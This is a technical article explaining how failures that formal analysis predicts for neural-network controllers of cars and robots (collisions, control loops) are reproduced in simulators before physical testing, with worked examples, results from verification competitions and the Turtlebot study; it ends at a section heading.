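# Reproducing formally predicted failures of AI systems in simulation before physical testing

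## Formal models, simulators and physical tests

To reproduce a formally predicted failure, engineers take a situation in which a mathematical analysis shows an AI-controlled machine breaking a safety rule, and recreate it in a simulator to see whether the machine breaks the rule there too. They do this before risking a real car or robot, and before redesigning anything based on the mathematics alone. The practice draws on formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic and proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Programmers developed these methods for safety-critical software, and roboticists now want them for neural networks, which are functions whose many numerical weights come from training on data. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: people can seldom interpret such a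 network, it copes badly with conditions unlike its training, and inputs crafted to mislead it often succeed.

An engineer can examine a machine of this kind at three levels. A formal model is a mathematical description of the controller, the machine and its surroundings that a tool can analyse exhaustively or by proof. A simulator is a program that steps a more detailed virtual version of the machine through time, often running the real control software. The hardware is the physical car or robot, tested on a track or in a laboratory. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, used all three to examine a robot that hands objects to a person.

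### A car following another car

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) presents a formal model of two cars in a single lane, with an AI controller in the rear car. Each car is a point with a position, speed and acceleration. Neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed. The front car may change its acceleration at any moment to any value its engine and brakes allow. The controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the rear car's brakes always deliver at least a stated minimum force. The model omits tyres, slopes and cameras.

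A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. Here, the specification is that the distance between the two points never falls below L, the length of a car. Engineers usually write specifications in a temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", so that a computer can check a recorded drive against them.

Choosing a safety requirement is harder than writing it down. "Never collide" is too strict, because a robot standing still in a corner cannot prevent somebody from driving into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore distinguishes several notions of safety. Passive safety requires the robot to be at rest whenever a moving obstacle hits it. A robot can meet that standard and still stop right in front of a vehicle that has no room left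 to brake, so passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. The same collision can satisfy passive safety and violate passive friendly safety, so a predicted failure is only meaningful relative to a particular specification.

The controller and its surroundings form a closed loop, in which each affects the other over time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a standard test problem of this type, in which a car holds a set speed and keeps its distance from a lead car that brakes abruptly. The controller is a small neural network with five layers of 20 units. It receives the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the difference in speed. Its output changes the car's motion, which changes the distance, and the new distance goes back in as input, so one can judge whether a single output is safe only by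 working out what happens next.

A counterexample is a concrete input, state or sequence of steps that violates the specification in the formal model. In an invented example, two cars travel at 30 m/s, one behind the other, with their front bumpers 25 m apart. Each is 5 m long and can brake at 5 m/s². The follower's controller runs once a second, and its network outputs "hold speed" just as the car in front brakes as hard as it can. Each car needs 90 m to stop, so the car in front would stop 115 m from the follower's starting point. The follower travels 30 m before its controller runs again, so it would stop at 120 m. The cars collide after 4.5 seconds, with the follower still moving at 12.5 m/s. If the follower had braked at once, the front bumpers would have stayed 25 m apart.

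The safety condition that Prebet and colleagues proved also mainly compares stopping points in this way. It is an inequality over all positions, speeds, reaction times and braking forces within the stated limits, and it guarantees safety for a trip of any length. A tool can then look for every state in which the network's output violates the inequality, without simulating any drives.

A simulator runs one case at a time, and someone must first fix every parameter: the starting gap, both speeds and the moment the front car brakes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, call a complete set of these choices a test case. Executing a test case gives a simulation run, and the record of that run over time is a trace. Engineers often use the trace to compute a robustness value, ρ, which measures how far the run was from violating the specification.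 For the two cars, ρ is the smallest gap during the run minus 5 m. It is 20 m if the follower brakes at once and negative if the follower hits the car in front.

### Coverage against realism

Webster and colleagues describe the choice between formal models, simulators and physical tests as a trade-off between realism and "coverability", meaning how much of a model a technique can examine. Formal analysis has the most coverability and the least realism. A single calculation can cover all speeds up to any maximum, whereas a simulation run needs a specific speed and a specific maximum. Mitsch and colleagues point out that formal analysis cannot establish whether the model resembles the world. If the brakes in the model are better than the brakes on the car, a proof that two points on a line never meet does not show that the real car will avoid a collision.

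Exhaustive analysis also struggles with large networks. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, considered networks with millions of parameters generally too large for it. Researchers have since tried larger networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the test problems. But that problem is only to determine whether altered pixels can change the classifier's answer in a single call, without modelling a car's motion. Closed-loop problems still use much smaller networks, as the network with five layers of 20 units suggests.

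Simulation can represent a system in more detail than a formal model, but it does not cover every possible behavior. A machine in a closed loop fails through a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with time. If the car in front can do one of three things each second, 20 seconds of driving allow about 3.5 billion sequences. That is too many to run, and a thousand runs without a failure do not rule out a failure in the next one.

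Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) compare the two kinds of coverage in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They trained four small networks to steer from camera images in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and drove each in clear weather, in fog, at night and in low sun. They then calculated from the network weights, without further driving, how far the steering could drift if a disturbance took any strength between none and full at each point along the road. One road had 133 such points, so trying only ten strengths at each would take 10<sup>133</sup> drives. The calculation took a few minutes on one graphics processor, about as long as simulating a single case.

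Twelve of their sixteen cases allow a real comparison; the other four are in clear weather, so there is no disturbance to calculate with. The calculation and the drive gave the same verdict in ten of the twelve. In the other two, the car kept its lane but the calculation did not guarantee that it would, because the calculation allows fog to vary from one point to the next, whereas every drive used a single strength for the whole road. The team set one constant in its safety criterion from the highway drives, so the perfect agreement on the highway is partly due to that choice, although the verdicts there hold for a fair range of values of that constant. On the second road, the calculation placed some of the worst steering errors at intermediate strengths that nobody has yet driven, even in the simulator, so those predictions remain untested.

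Physical tests are the most realistic, but far fewer of them can be run. For their track tests, Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people and half a day to set up and calibrate, then another half day for around 25 runs of 10 to 15 minutes each. Experiments with human volunteers also require safety assessments and face ethical limits, and a partly developed machine may be too dangerous to test near people. Demonstrating safety through mileage alone is impractical too. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million km, it would take some 6.6 billion km of test driving to show statistically that an automated car does better.

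### The workflow

Since no level is sufficient alone, engineers can use the cheap, exhaustive one to decide what to try on the others. In order, with the two cars as the example:

1. Write the specification (the gap never falls below L) and the formal model in which it should hold.
2. Run the formal analysis. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, a query can end in a proof that the property holds, in a counterexample, or in no answer within the time limit. The last of these settles nothing.
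3. Collect the counterexamples. Some tools return one; the tool that Prebet and colleagues used can list whole regions of violating inputs, each with a representative point.
4. Reproduce them in simulation. The engineer starts the simulator from the counterexample and supplies whatever the formal model left out, such as the road surface or the behaviour of other traffic. A run counts as a reproduction if it violates the same specification for the same reason. If the follower was supposed to brake too late and instead hits a car that swerved in from the next lane, the prediction is still untested.
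5. Choose a few cases for physical testing, among those that the available equipment can stage safely.
6. Compare the results from the three levels.
7. Correct whichever part was wrong.

The last step is less obvious than it sounds, because the machine is only one possible source of the disagreement. Webster and colleagues name three others: a system model that does not match reality or the other models, a requirement translated wrongly into logic or code, and errors in the tools, including rounding. In the two-car example, if a predicted crash does not appear in simulation, the formal model may assume weaker brakes than the simulated car has. The engineer must then find out how strong the real car's brakes are before changing either the formal model or the simulation.

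Projects also don't work through the list in a single pass. Webster and colleagues deliberately leave the order open, because a surprise at any level can lead the engineer to revise a model or a requirement at another. Many projects stop before physical testing. Prebet and colleagues, for example, ran a simulator from their counterexamples but did not test a physical car.

### Plain simulation testing and falsification

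Two other practices look similar from outside, since both also end with a simulated crash.

In plain simulation testing, an engineer starts without a prediction, picks situations from experience, from accident records or at random, and runs them to see what happens. This finds common faults well enough but can miss rare ones for a very long time. For example, if the simulated front car always brakes gently, the two-car failure above will never appear, however many runs the tester does.

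Falsification is a guided search. Like the workflow above, it needs a formal specification, but it does not need a model that a tool can prove things about. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the usual formulation, in which the search varies the simulation's inputs to make ρ as small as possible and stops when ρ drops below zero. In its worked example, a car starts from rest and must stay under a speed limit for a set time, while the search varies throttle and brake. One run stays under the limit with ρ = +0.42, and another exceeds it with ρ = −0.21, which makes it a counterexample. Because ρ tends to change abruptly as the inputs change, most searches rely on trial-and-error optimisation. They can treat the controller as a black box, so they can handle complete driving software that is far too complex for formal proof. However, a search that finds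 no counterexample does not prove that none exists.

The evidence gained from reproducing a failure in simulation depends on where the failure came from. Falsification finds failures by searching in the simulator, so running one again in the same simulator checks only whether the result is repeatable, not whether the simulator is accurate. When the simulator reproduces a formally predicted failure, two separate descriptions of the machine agree where they might have disagreed.

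That agreement is stronger evidence the more independently the formal model and the simulator were built. Both rest on assumptions about the physics, as Mitsch and colleagues note, and if one engineer enters the same wrong braking force in both, they will agree and both be wrong. Only hardware tests can expose such an error. Yet some of the best-known hardware evidence, the track tests in which Fremont and colleagues' self-driving car struck a pedestrian dummy, comes from falsification. It is direct evidence on whether simulated failures carry over to a real car, but only indirect evidence on whether failures predicted from a formal model do.

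## How formal tools predict a failure

Some formal tools analyse a single call to the neural network, while others analyse the network and the machine together over time. Depending on the tool, the prediction may be an input to the network, a starting state from which the machine fails, or a probability of failure.

### Solver queries on a neural network

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual form of a query about a single call to a network. The engineer supplies the trained network N, a precondition P that limits the inputs to those of interest, and a condition Q on the output, normally the negation of the requirement. The solver then searches for an input x that satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)). If it finds one, it returns SAT (for "satisfiable") together with the input, which is a counterexample to the requirement. If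 it establishes that no such input exists, it returns UNSAT, which means that the requirement holds for every input that P allows.

Amir and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and passes it through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input (2, 3), the weighted sums are 20 and −7, the ReLUs turn these into 20 and 0, and the output is 40. Suppose the output must always stay below 7. P then allows every input, and Q is "the output is 7 or more". A solver returns SAT with an input such as (0, 2), for which the output is 22. It could equally have returned (2, 3), because a solver has to return only one violating input, which need not be the worst or the most likely.

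A solver can cover infinitely many inputs because each ReLU has only two modes, passing its sum on or giving zero. Once the mode of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear formula, and a standard algorithm can determine exactly whether any input satisfies P and Q. Each ReLU doubles the number of possible cases, so 32 ReLUs give up to 4.3 billion. Practical solvers therefore calculate a range for each unit from the ranges of the inputs, layer by layer. A unit whose sum always lies between 3 and 8 can only be in the first mode, which removes half the cases. If the range of the final output excludes a violation, the solver can stop. Otherwise it splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates tighter ranges for each. This method is called branch and bound. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best tools in the 2026 competition use it and run the range calculations on graphics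 processors.

The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. If two units always compute the same number between 0 and 1, and the output is their difference, the true output is always 0. A tool that tracks each unit separately gets a range from −1 to 1, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5. It has to split the problem further and may run out of time.

A query that ends in a timeout or in "unknown" doesn't predict whether the network will violate the property being checked. The 2026 results include unresolved queries of both kinds. On 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers, the tool PyRAT found one counterexample and no proofs, but the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, found 36 counterexamples, so most of the queries PyRAT left unresolved had violations. On 194 queries about networks for databases and video streaming, the tool NNV proved 31, but α,β-CROWN proved all 194,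 so none of the queries NNV left unresolved had a violation.

A SAT answer is easier to check than an UNSAT answer, because anyone can run the network on the input that comes with it. An UNSAT answer depends on the tool being free of errors, and eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from one new tool with a bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a checkable proof with every UNSAT answer.

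### Reachable sets of a closed loop

A tool has to follow the closed loop to determine whether a car eventually hits something. A reachable set contains every state the loop could be in at a given moment, for all starting states in a stated range. The tool calculates which outputs the network could give for any state in the current set. It then applies the equations of motion for one control period to get the next set, and repeats. If no set contains an unsafe state, the specification holds for the time covered.

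*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such tools, which includes the car-following problem from the previous section. The front car starts 79 to 100 m ahead at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The front car then slows down, and for the next 5 seconds the distance between the cars must stay above 10 m plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds, about 52 m at the start. The network runs every 0.1 seconds, so the calculation passes through it 50 times. All four tools proved that the distance stays above this limit, the slowest in just over 3 seconds.

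Reachable sets, like the ranges above, are usually too large. The tool encloses the true set in a shape it can calculate with, and the excess carries over into the next step. An overlap with the unsafe states is therefore not yet a predicted failure. To predict one, the tools look for a single starting state that leads to a violation. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA recomputes it with small sets around the path, because an ordinary simulation contains numerical errors. JuliaReach does much the same from a chosen point. In a problem about a simple airplane, it started from the highest value in each dimension, and the airplane left its permitted range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. Such a prediction includes a starting state and a time, which is close to what a simulator needs.

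The result still depends on what the model assumes about everyone other than the AI system. In one problem, a network advises a pilot once a second to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow the advice with several different accelerations. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and another tool, CROWN-Reach, proved that it stays clear of the other aircraft if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near-collision if the pilot always picks the worst one.

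A tool's timing assumptions can also change its verdict. immrax treats the network as running continuously rather than at fixed intervals, and it found a violation for a pendulum controller that three other tools had proved correct. Both verdicts can be right for their own models, but the other tools analysed the controller as the problem defines it.

Inconclusive answers are common here too. CORA gave no answer for one double-pendulum controller, which CROWN-Reach proved correct in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 14 minutes. In a problem where one spacecraft docks with another, the simulated runs look stable, but CORA's reachable set grows until it is useless, and no tool in the competition has settled the problem.

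### Proofs about continuous motion

Unlike a reachable set, which covers a fixed number of seconds, a proof can cover a trip of any length. Prebet and colleagues used KeYmaera X for their highway controller. It checks proofs in differential dynamic logic, whose formulas combine a controller's discrete choices with differential equations for the motion between them. The main step is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and is preserved by each control cycle. By induction, the condition then holds after any number of cycles.

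The two cars from the previous section make a simplified example. Let d be the distance between the front bumpers, v<sub>f</sub> and v<sub>r</sub> the speeds of the front and rear cars, b the braking of both cars, and L the length of a car. The invariant is that d is at least L and that the rear car, if it brakes now, can stop at least L behind the point where the front car would stop:

d + v<sub>f</sub>²/2b ≥ v<sub>r</sub>²/2b + L

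Braking preserves this condition. Holding speed for a control period of T seconds uses up a further v<sub>r</sub>T metres, so it is safe only if

d + v<sub>f</sub>²/2b ≥ v<sub>r</sub>T + v<sub>r</sub>²/2b + L

The question about unlimited driving is now a query about a single call to the network. P describes all states that satisfy the invariant, and Q describes the output "hold speed" in a state where the second inequality fails. With the figures from the earlier example, the left-hand side is 115 m, which satisfies the first inequality (95 m required) but not the second (125 m required). If the network outputs "hold speed" in this state, the solver can return the state as a counterexample. If the solver returns UNSAT for every unsafe output, the proof extends to the network.

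A SAT answer to such a query gives a state in which the cars collide only if the front car brakes hard at that moment. It does not show whether the rear car would ever reach this state from an ordinary start. Anyone reproducing the failure in a simulator must therefore set both the state and the front car's behaviour.

The squared speeds make these queries harder because many network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The 2026 competition included 50 queries about a cruise controller with non-linear conditions. α,β-CROWN answered all of them, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools each found 17 counterexamples, so each contradicts at least one of α,β-CROWN's proofs. None of the three tools lost points, probably because a competition rule allows counterexamples that miss the output condition by no more than 0.0001. A predicted failure that marginal could disappear if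 the same network were rounded differently.

### Probabilities

Model checking, as Manganaris and colleagues define it, explores all possible executions of a discrete model and returns a violating sequence if there is one. In probabilistic model checking, each step of the model also has a probability. The chance p(s) of eventually failing from state s is the average of the chances from the possible next states, weighted by how likely each is:

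p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · p(s′)

The probability of failure is 1 in a failed state and 0 in a state from which failure is impossible. The tool solves the equations for the probabilities in all states at once. Where the model leaves a choice open, such as the pilot's acceleration, the tool can calculate the highest and lowest probability of failure over all possible choices.

Suppose the front car brakes hard in any given second with probability 0.001, and the rear car is too close at that moment in one case out of 50. The chance of a crash is then 0.00002 per second, or about 7% in an hour of driving. If the rear car is too close in one case out of 25, the chance in an hour is about 13%. Someone has to supply these figures, and an error in them produces a nearly proportional error in the prediction. A single simulation run can't confirm or refute a probability, so reproducing such a prediction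 takes many runs.

### The Turtlebot study

Amir and colleagues applied solver queries to controllers for a real robot, the Turtlebot 3, a research platform less than 20 cm long, wide and high. The robot has to reach a target without a map, using only its current sensor readings. Each controller is a neural network with nine inputs. Seven are distances measured by lidar (laser) beams, which are 30° apart and reach one metre. The other two are the angle and distance to the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU units and three outputs, one for each action: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left on the spot, or turn 30° right on the spot. The robot carries out the action with the highest output. Earlier work had used 64 units per layer, but 16 worked about as well and made the queries faster.

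The team trained the controllers, or policies, in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the network by trial and error to earn a reward. They used three standard algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO), each with 52 random starting points and five lengths of training, which gave 780 policies. All of them had reached the target in at least 96% of training attempts, so there was little reason to prefer one to another by that measure.

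They then checked six requirements for each policy, three about collisions and three about loops. For a forward collision, P sets the central beam between 13.5 and 18.5 cm and every other beam to at least 20 cm. The lower limit is 13.5 cm because the lidar sits in the middle of the robot. Q requires the "forward" output to be the highest. If both hold, the robot would hit the obstacle within two steps, although it had room to turn away. The queries for left and right collisions put the obstacle 30° to one side.

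Loops involve several calls to the network. In an alternating loop, the robot turns right and then left, which brings back the same view. Since the policy always gives the same output for the same input, the robot repeats the two turns forever. In a left or right cycle, the robot makes twelve turns in the same direction and ends up where it began.

The readings in consecutive steps must be consistent, because an obstacle cannot vanish when the robot turns. This constraint is difficult to express without a map, so the team set the angle between neighbouring beams equal to the turning angle. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before. If the readings were l<sub>1</sub> to l<sub>7</sub> from left to right, they become l<sub>2</sub> to l<sub>8</sub>, and only l<sub>8</sub> is new. The angle to the target changes by a twelfth of a full turn, and the distance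 to it stays the same. With this "sliding window", twelve steps involve at most 18 separate distances instead of 84. The query still contains twelve copies of the network, with 384 ReLUs in total.

The team checked each of 780 policies against six requirements, for a total of 4,680 queries, using the solver Marabou with a limit of 12 hours per query. Each cell shows the number of policies that violated the requirement, the number that met it, and the number without an answer.

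| Requirement: no ... | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward collision | 248 / 12 / 0 | 254 / 6 / 0 | 197 / 63 / 0 |
| left collision | 259 / 1 / 0 | 255 / 5 / 0 | 196 / 64 / 0 |
| right collision | 258 / 2 / 0 | 252 / 8 / 0 | 207 / 53 / 0 |
| alternating loop | 260 / 0 / 0 | 145 / 115 / 0 | 214 / 45 / 1 |
| left cycle | 56 / 77 / 127 | 5 / 185 / 70 | 26 / 198 / 36 |
| right cycle | 56 / 61 / 143 | 120 / 97 / 43 | 30 / 198 / 32 |

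Of the 780 policies, 752 violated at least one collision requirement and 778 violated at least one of the six requirements. The two that violated none were both trained with PPO. One moves forward when an obstacle straight ahead is a little over 42 cm away. The other never moves forward when the obstacle is closer than 88 cm, which can keep a robot from reaching a target near an obstacle.

Collision queries usually took seconds and alternating-loop queries minutes, but queries about twelve-step cycles usually took hours, and 29% of them produced no answer. These unanswered queries affect the comparison between algorithms. The paper reports violations in 44.8% of the DDQN cycle queries that produced an answer. More than half of all DDQN cycle queries produced none, so the true share could be anywhere between 22% and 73%.

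To compare the algorithms fairly, the team in this study counted a violation only if the wrong action had the highest output by a clear margin, which they set from the differences between the two highest outputs in ordinary runs. The two policies that passed with an UNSAT answer could therefore still choose a wrong action by a smaller margin.

The robots may rarely crash despite the high number of violations, because P allows any combination of readings within its limits and a single bad combination is enough for SAT. The same policies had succeeded in at least 96% of training attempts, so most attempts evidently avoided the dangerous readings or the policies handled them well. How often a violating reading occurs depends on the rooms the robot drives through, which the queries don't describe. Reinforce and PPO normally produce policies that pick actions at random with certain probabilities,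 but the team made these policies always take the most likely action. For the original random policies, according to an appendix, the method can detect that a violation is possible but not how likely it is.

#### Comparison with gradient attacks

A gradient attack can find violations with less computation than a solver. It starts from one input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that most favours the wrong action. Amir and colleagues tried this on all 2,340 collision queries and found 1,421 violations, while the solver found 2,126. The attack found 88% of the violations for Reinforce but only 53% for DDQN. It started only once per query, from the middle of the allowed range, and repeated attempts from other points would probably have found more.

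The 2026 competition suggests that the advantage of full verification varies a good deal between problems. A deliberately simple tool that uses only gradients to search for counterexamples found 1,007, or 85% of the winner's 1,182. But on a set of problems whose designers had hidden violations from gradient searches, it found none and the winner found 45. Like falsification, a gradient search can't return UNSAT.

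#### Simulation and hardware

The paper illustrates some of the predicted loops in simulation. In one, the simulated Turtlebot turns right and left indefinitely without approaching its target. When the team added an obstacle 30° to the robot's left, the readings changed, and the robot escaped the loop and reached the target. Another sequence shows a complete cycle of right turns. The paper doesn't report how many counterexamples the team ran in the simulator.

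The team also tested policies on the physical robot and published a video. They describe these experiments as extensive and report that the policies the solver had flagged were indeed flawed. But neither the paper nor its five appendices gives the number of physical trials, the number of policies tested or the share of trials in which the predicted failure occurred. The study is therefore evidence that failures predicted from a network can appear on a real robot, but it can't support an estimate of how often they do. It is especially uncertain whether predicted loops would persist on the robot, because real lidar readings vary slightly from moment to moment, and a loop lasts only if the policy makes the same choices for all the nearby readings as well.

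### How large a system the tools can handle

The tools can now handle single calls of networks much larger than the Turtlebot's, which has 32 hidden units. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later, the competition had 13 tools and 30 sets, and the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Almost a third of those queries concerned two text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each, so the overall rate is weak evidence about large networks. Only 18 queries concerned the image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

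How hard a network is to verify depends on its type as well as its size. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 queries about them within the 100-second limit for each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples from the set and warn that it may not reveal false proofs.

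In the closed-loop competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe, no controller has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The 12 problems and nearly all the verdicts were the same as in 2025, although one tool became considerably faster. Verification is difficult partly because controllers run so often. A controller that balances a pole on a cart runs every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in 10 seconds, and CORA could verify it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width. Researchers have also calculated reachable sets for a small racing car that steers by lidar, again with a small network.

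Formal tools cannot yet analyze a whole vision-language-action policy. These networks take camera images and an instruction in words and output a robot's movements. They often have billions of parameters, over 10,000 times as many as the competition's vision transformers. A formal analysis would have to cover hundreds of calls to the network and model how each movement changes the next image. Manganaris and colleagues observe that the complexity that makes learned policies capable also appears to limit confidence in them. For now, engineers can apply formal analysis to a small part of such a robot, such as a simple controller that overrides the large network near obstacles. To find failures of the whole policy, they must rely on falsification and ordinary simulation tests.

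## From a counterexample to a simulation run

Suppose a solver reports that a car's neural network fails in the following state. Two cars drive at 20 m/s in a single lane with a 15 m gap between them, and each can brake at 5 m/s². The leader brakes as hard as it can. The follower's network runs once a second and outputs "idle", which means holding the current speed, so the follower starts braking a second late. It needs 60 m to stop, 20 m before it brakes and 40 m while braking. The leader stops after 40 m, and adding the 15 m gap gives the follower only 55 m. In the formal model, the cars touch after 3.5 seconds, with the follower still moving at 7.5 m/s and the leader at 2.5 m/s.

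An engineer can rule out some reported counterexamples with quick calculations before starting a simulator. The rest need a good deal of preparation.

### Replaying the network's output

The quickest check is to run the deployed network once on the reported input and see whether it outputs "idle". It may not, because the solver and the car can get slightly different results from the same network. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, and the rounding error in a long sum depends on the order in which the processor adds the terms, which can differ between a graphics card and an ordinary processor. This makes no difference if the network scores "idle" at 0.73 and "brake" at 0.41, but if the two scores agree to six decimal places, the network in the car may output "brake" instead.

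In the 2025 neural-network verification competition, each counterexample had to include an input and the network's output. According to Kaulen and colleagues, some outputs were missing or differed from what onnxruntime, a program for running trained networks, computed from the same input. The organisers therefore ignored the submitted outputs and ran the inputs through onnxruntime. When tools disagreed about a query, the organisers accepted a reported violation only if its counterexample passed this check. Teams gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, so they had reason to check their counterexamples before submitting them.

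The organisers also found for the first time that some inputs violated the property on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed the condition by up to a millionth. With the tolerance, 433 verdicts changed from accepted proofs to errors, presumably because more counterexamples from other tools counted as valid. One tool, SobolBox, accounted for 382 of the 433.

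A tolerance makes sense for scoring, but an engineer preparing a simulation should instead require a margin, for example by asking the solver for an input at which "idle" wins by at least 0.01.

### Spurious counterexamples and abstraction refinement

If the deployed network does output "idle", approximations inside the solver no longer matter for that call. A counterexample from a closed-loop tool needs a further check, since the tool may have reported a violation only because its reachable sets were too large. The engineer can step the formal model's own equations forward from the reported starting state, using the reported actions, in a fraction of a second. If this path never violates the specification, the counterexample is spurious.

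The classic way to deal with spurious results automatically is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. An abstraction is a simplified model that groups many states together and allows everything the original model can do, and often more. A proof about the abstraction therefore holds for the original model as well, but a counterexample may not. The tool repeats three steps:

1. Analyse the abstraction. If it contains no violation, the original model is safe and the tool stops.
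2. Otherwise, try to follow the counterexample in the original model. If this succeeds, the counterexample is genuine and the tool stops.
3. If it fails, find the point where the path breaks off, split the group of states responsible, and start again.

For example, a different follower, also at 20 m/s, might have a network that brakes at once if the gap is below 22 m and otherwise idles for a second first. A crude abstraction puts all gaps between 10 and 30 m in one group. Because the network idles at some of these gaps, such as 25 m, and idling would cause a crash at others, such as 15 m, the abstraction contains a path on which the follower idles and crashes. No actual gap produces this path, since the network brakes at once at 15 m, and idling at 25 m still leaves 5 m between the stopped cars. Splitting the group at 22 m removes the false path, because the network always brakes at once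 in the lower part, and idling in the upper part leaves at least 2 m.

Each round removes a spurious counterexample, but distances and speeds vary continuously, so a tool can keep splitting groups without reaching an answer. Some verifiers for single networks also start with a coarse analysis and refine it, but they don't use a particular counterexample to decide what to refine. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV first checks a fixed number of sample inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it calculates a rough set of possible outputs, then a tighter one, and finally the exact set where it can, until it has a proof or runs out of time.

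Refinement can also save time when the simulator is slow. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the results of the annual competition for falsification tools. One entrant, ARIsTEO, is meant for models that take hours to run a single simulation. It fits a fast substitute model to recorded inputs and outputs, searches the substitute for failures and checks each one on the original. If the original does not fail in the same way, ARIsTEO uses the result to refine the substitute and searches again.

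Unlike an abstraction, such a substitute may lack behaviour that the original has, so the search can miss real failures as well as report false ones. In the competition results for a model of an automatic gearbox, ARIsTEO did better than random testing on one requirement and worse on another. The first requirement is that the car stays in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When the tools could choose the shape of the input signals, ARIsTEO found a violation in all ten trials and random testing in only three. The second requirement limits the car's speed when the engine turns slowly. Random testing found a violation of it in all ten trials and ARIsTEO in none.

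### Impossible and unreachable states

Replaying an input can confirm the network's output even if nothing in the world could produce that input. One set of problems in the 2025 competition concerns a camera that shifts or turns slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The specification gives each pixel value its own range, taken from all the images the camera would record during that movement. An image has 5,376 pixel values, and nearly all combinations of values within those ranges correspond to no camera position. A counterexample from this set may therefore be an image that the camera cannot take.

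A counterexample can also be possible but harmless. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call a reported violation a "false positive" if an expert in the field would not consider it a violation. For example, if the specification requires a gap of 2 m at all times, a following car that creeps up to 1.9 m in a traffic jam violates it, but few drivers would call that a failure. The specification needs to be corrected in such cases, because a better solver or simulator would not change the result.

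The engineer should also ask whether the follower could reach the reported state, 15 m behind the leader at 20 m/s, from a permitted start. A reachable-set tool can sometimes rule this out. If the calculated set doesn't include the state, the state is unreachable in the formal model, and the engineer can exclude it from future queries. If the set includes the state, the state may still be unreachable, because the calculated set may be too large. A single run that begins from a permitted start and passes through the state proves that it is reachable.

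A state that is unreachable in the formal model may still be worth simulating. In a model with two cars, a careful follower might never come within 30 m of the leader at this speed. On a real motorway, a third car can pull into the gap and become the new leader, 15 m ahead. The 15 m gap is then unreachable in the model only because the model leaves out lane changes.

### Setting up the simulator

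Concretisation turns the counterexample into a complete simulator set-up. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, such as "the car drives on a straight road at high speed". A logical scenario gives a range for each parameter, such as a speed of 10 to 20 m/s, and a concrete scenario gives a single value, such as 15 m/s. A counterexample region resembles a logical scenario and a single counterexample resembles a concrete one, but the region and the counterexample cover only the variables in the formal model.

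#### Translating the variables

Some of the translation only involves converting units and reference points, but mistakes are easy to make. If the simulator places cars by their centres, a 15 m gap between two 5 m cars becomes 20 m between centres. Networks also often receive scaled inputs. The network that Prebet and colleagues analysed receives the distance to the other car divided by five times the top speed, so with a top speed of 40 m/s, 15 m becomes 0.075.

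Braking takes more work because the formal model sets each car's deceleration at 5 m/s², while in a detailed simulator the deceleration results from the brakes, the tyres, the car's weight and the road surface. The engineer should therefore brake each simulated car on its own from 20 m/s and adjust the settings until it stops in 40 m.

#### Choosing a point from a region

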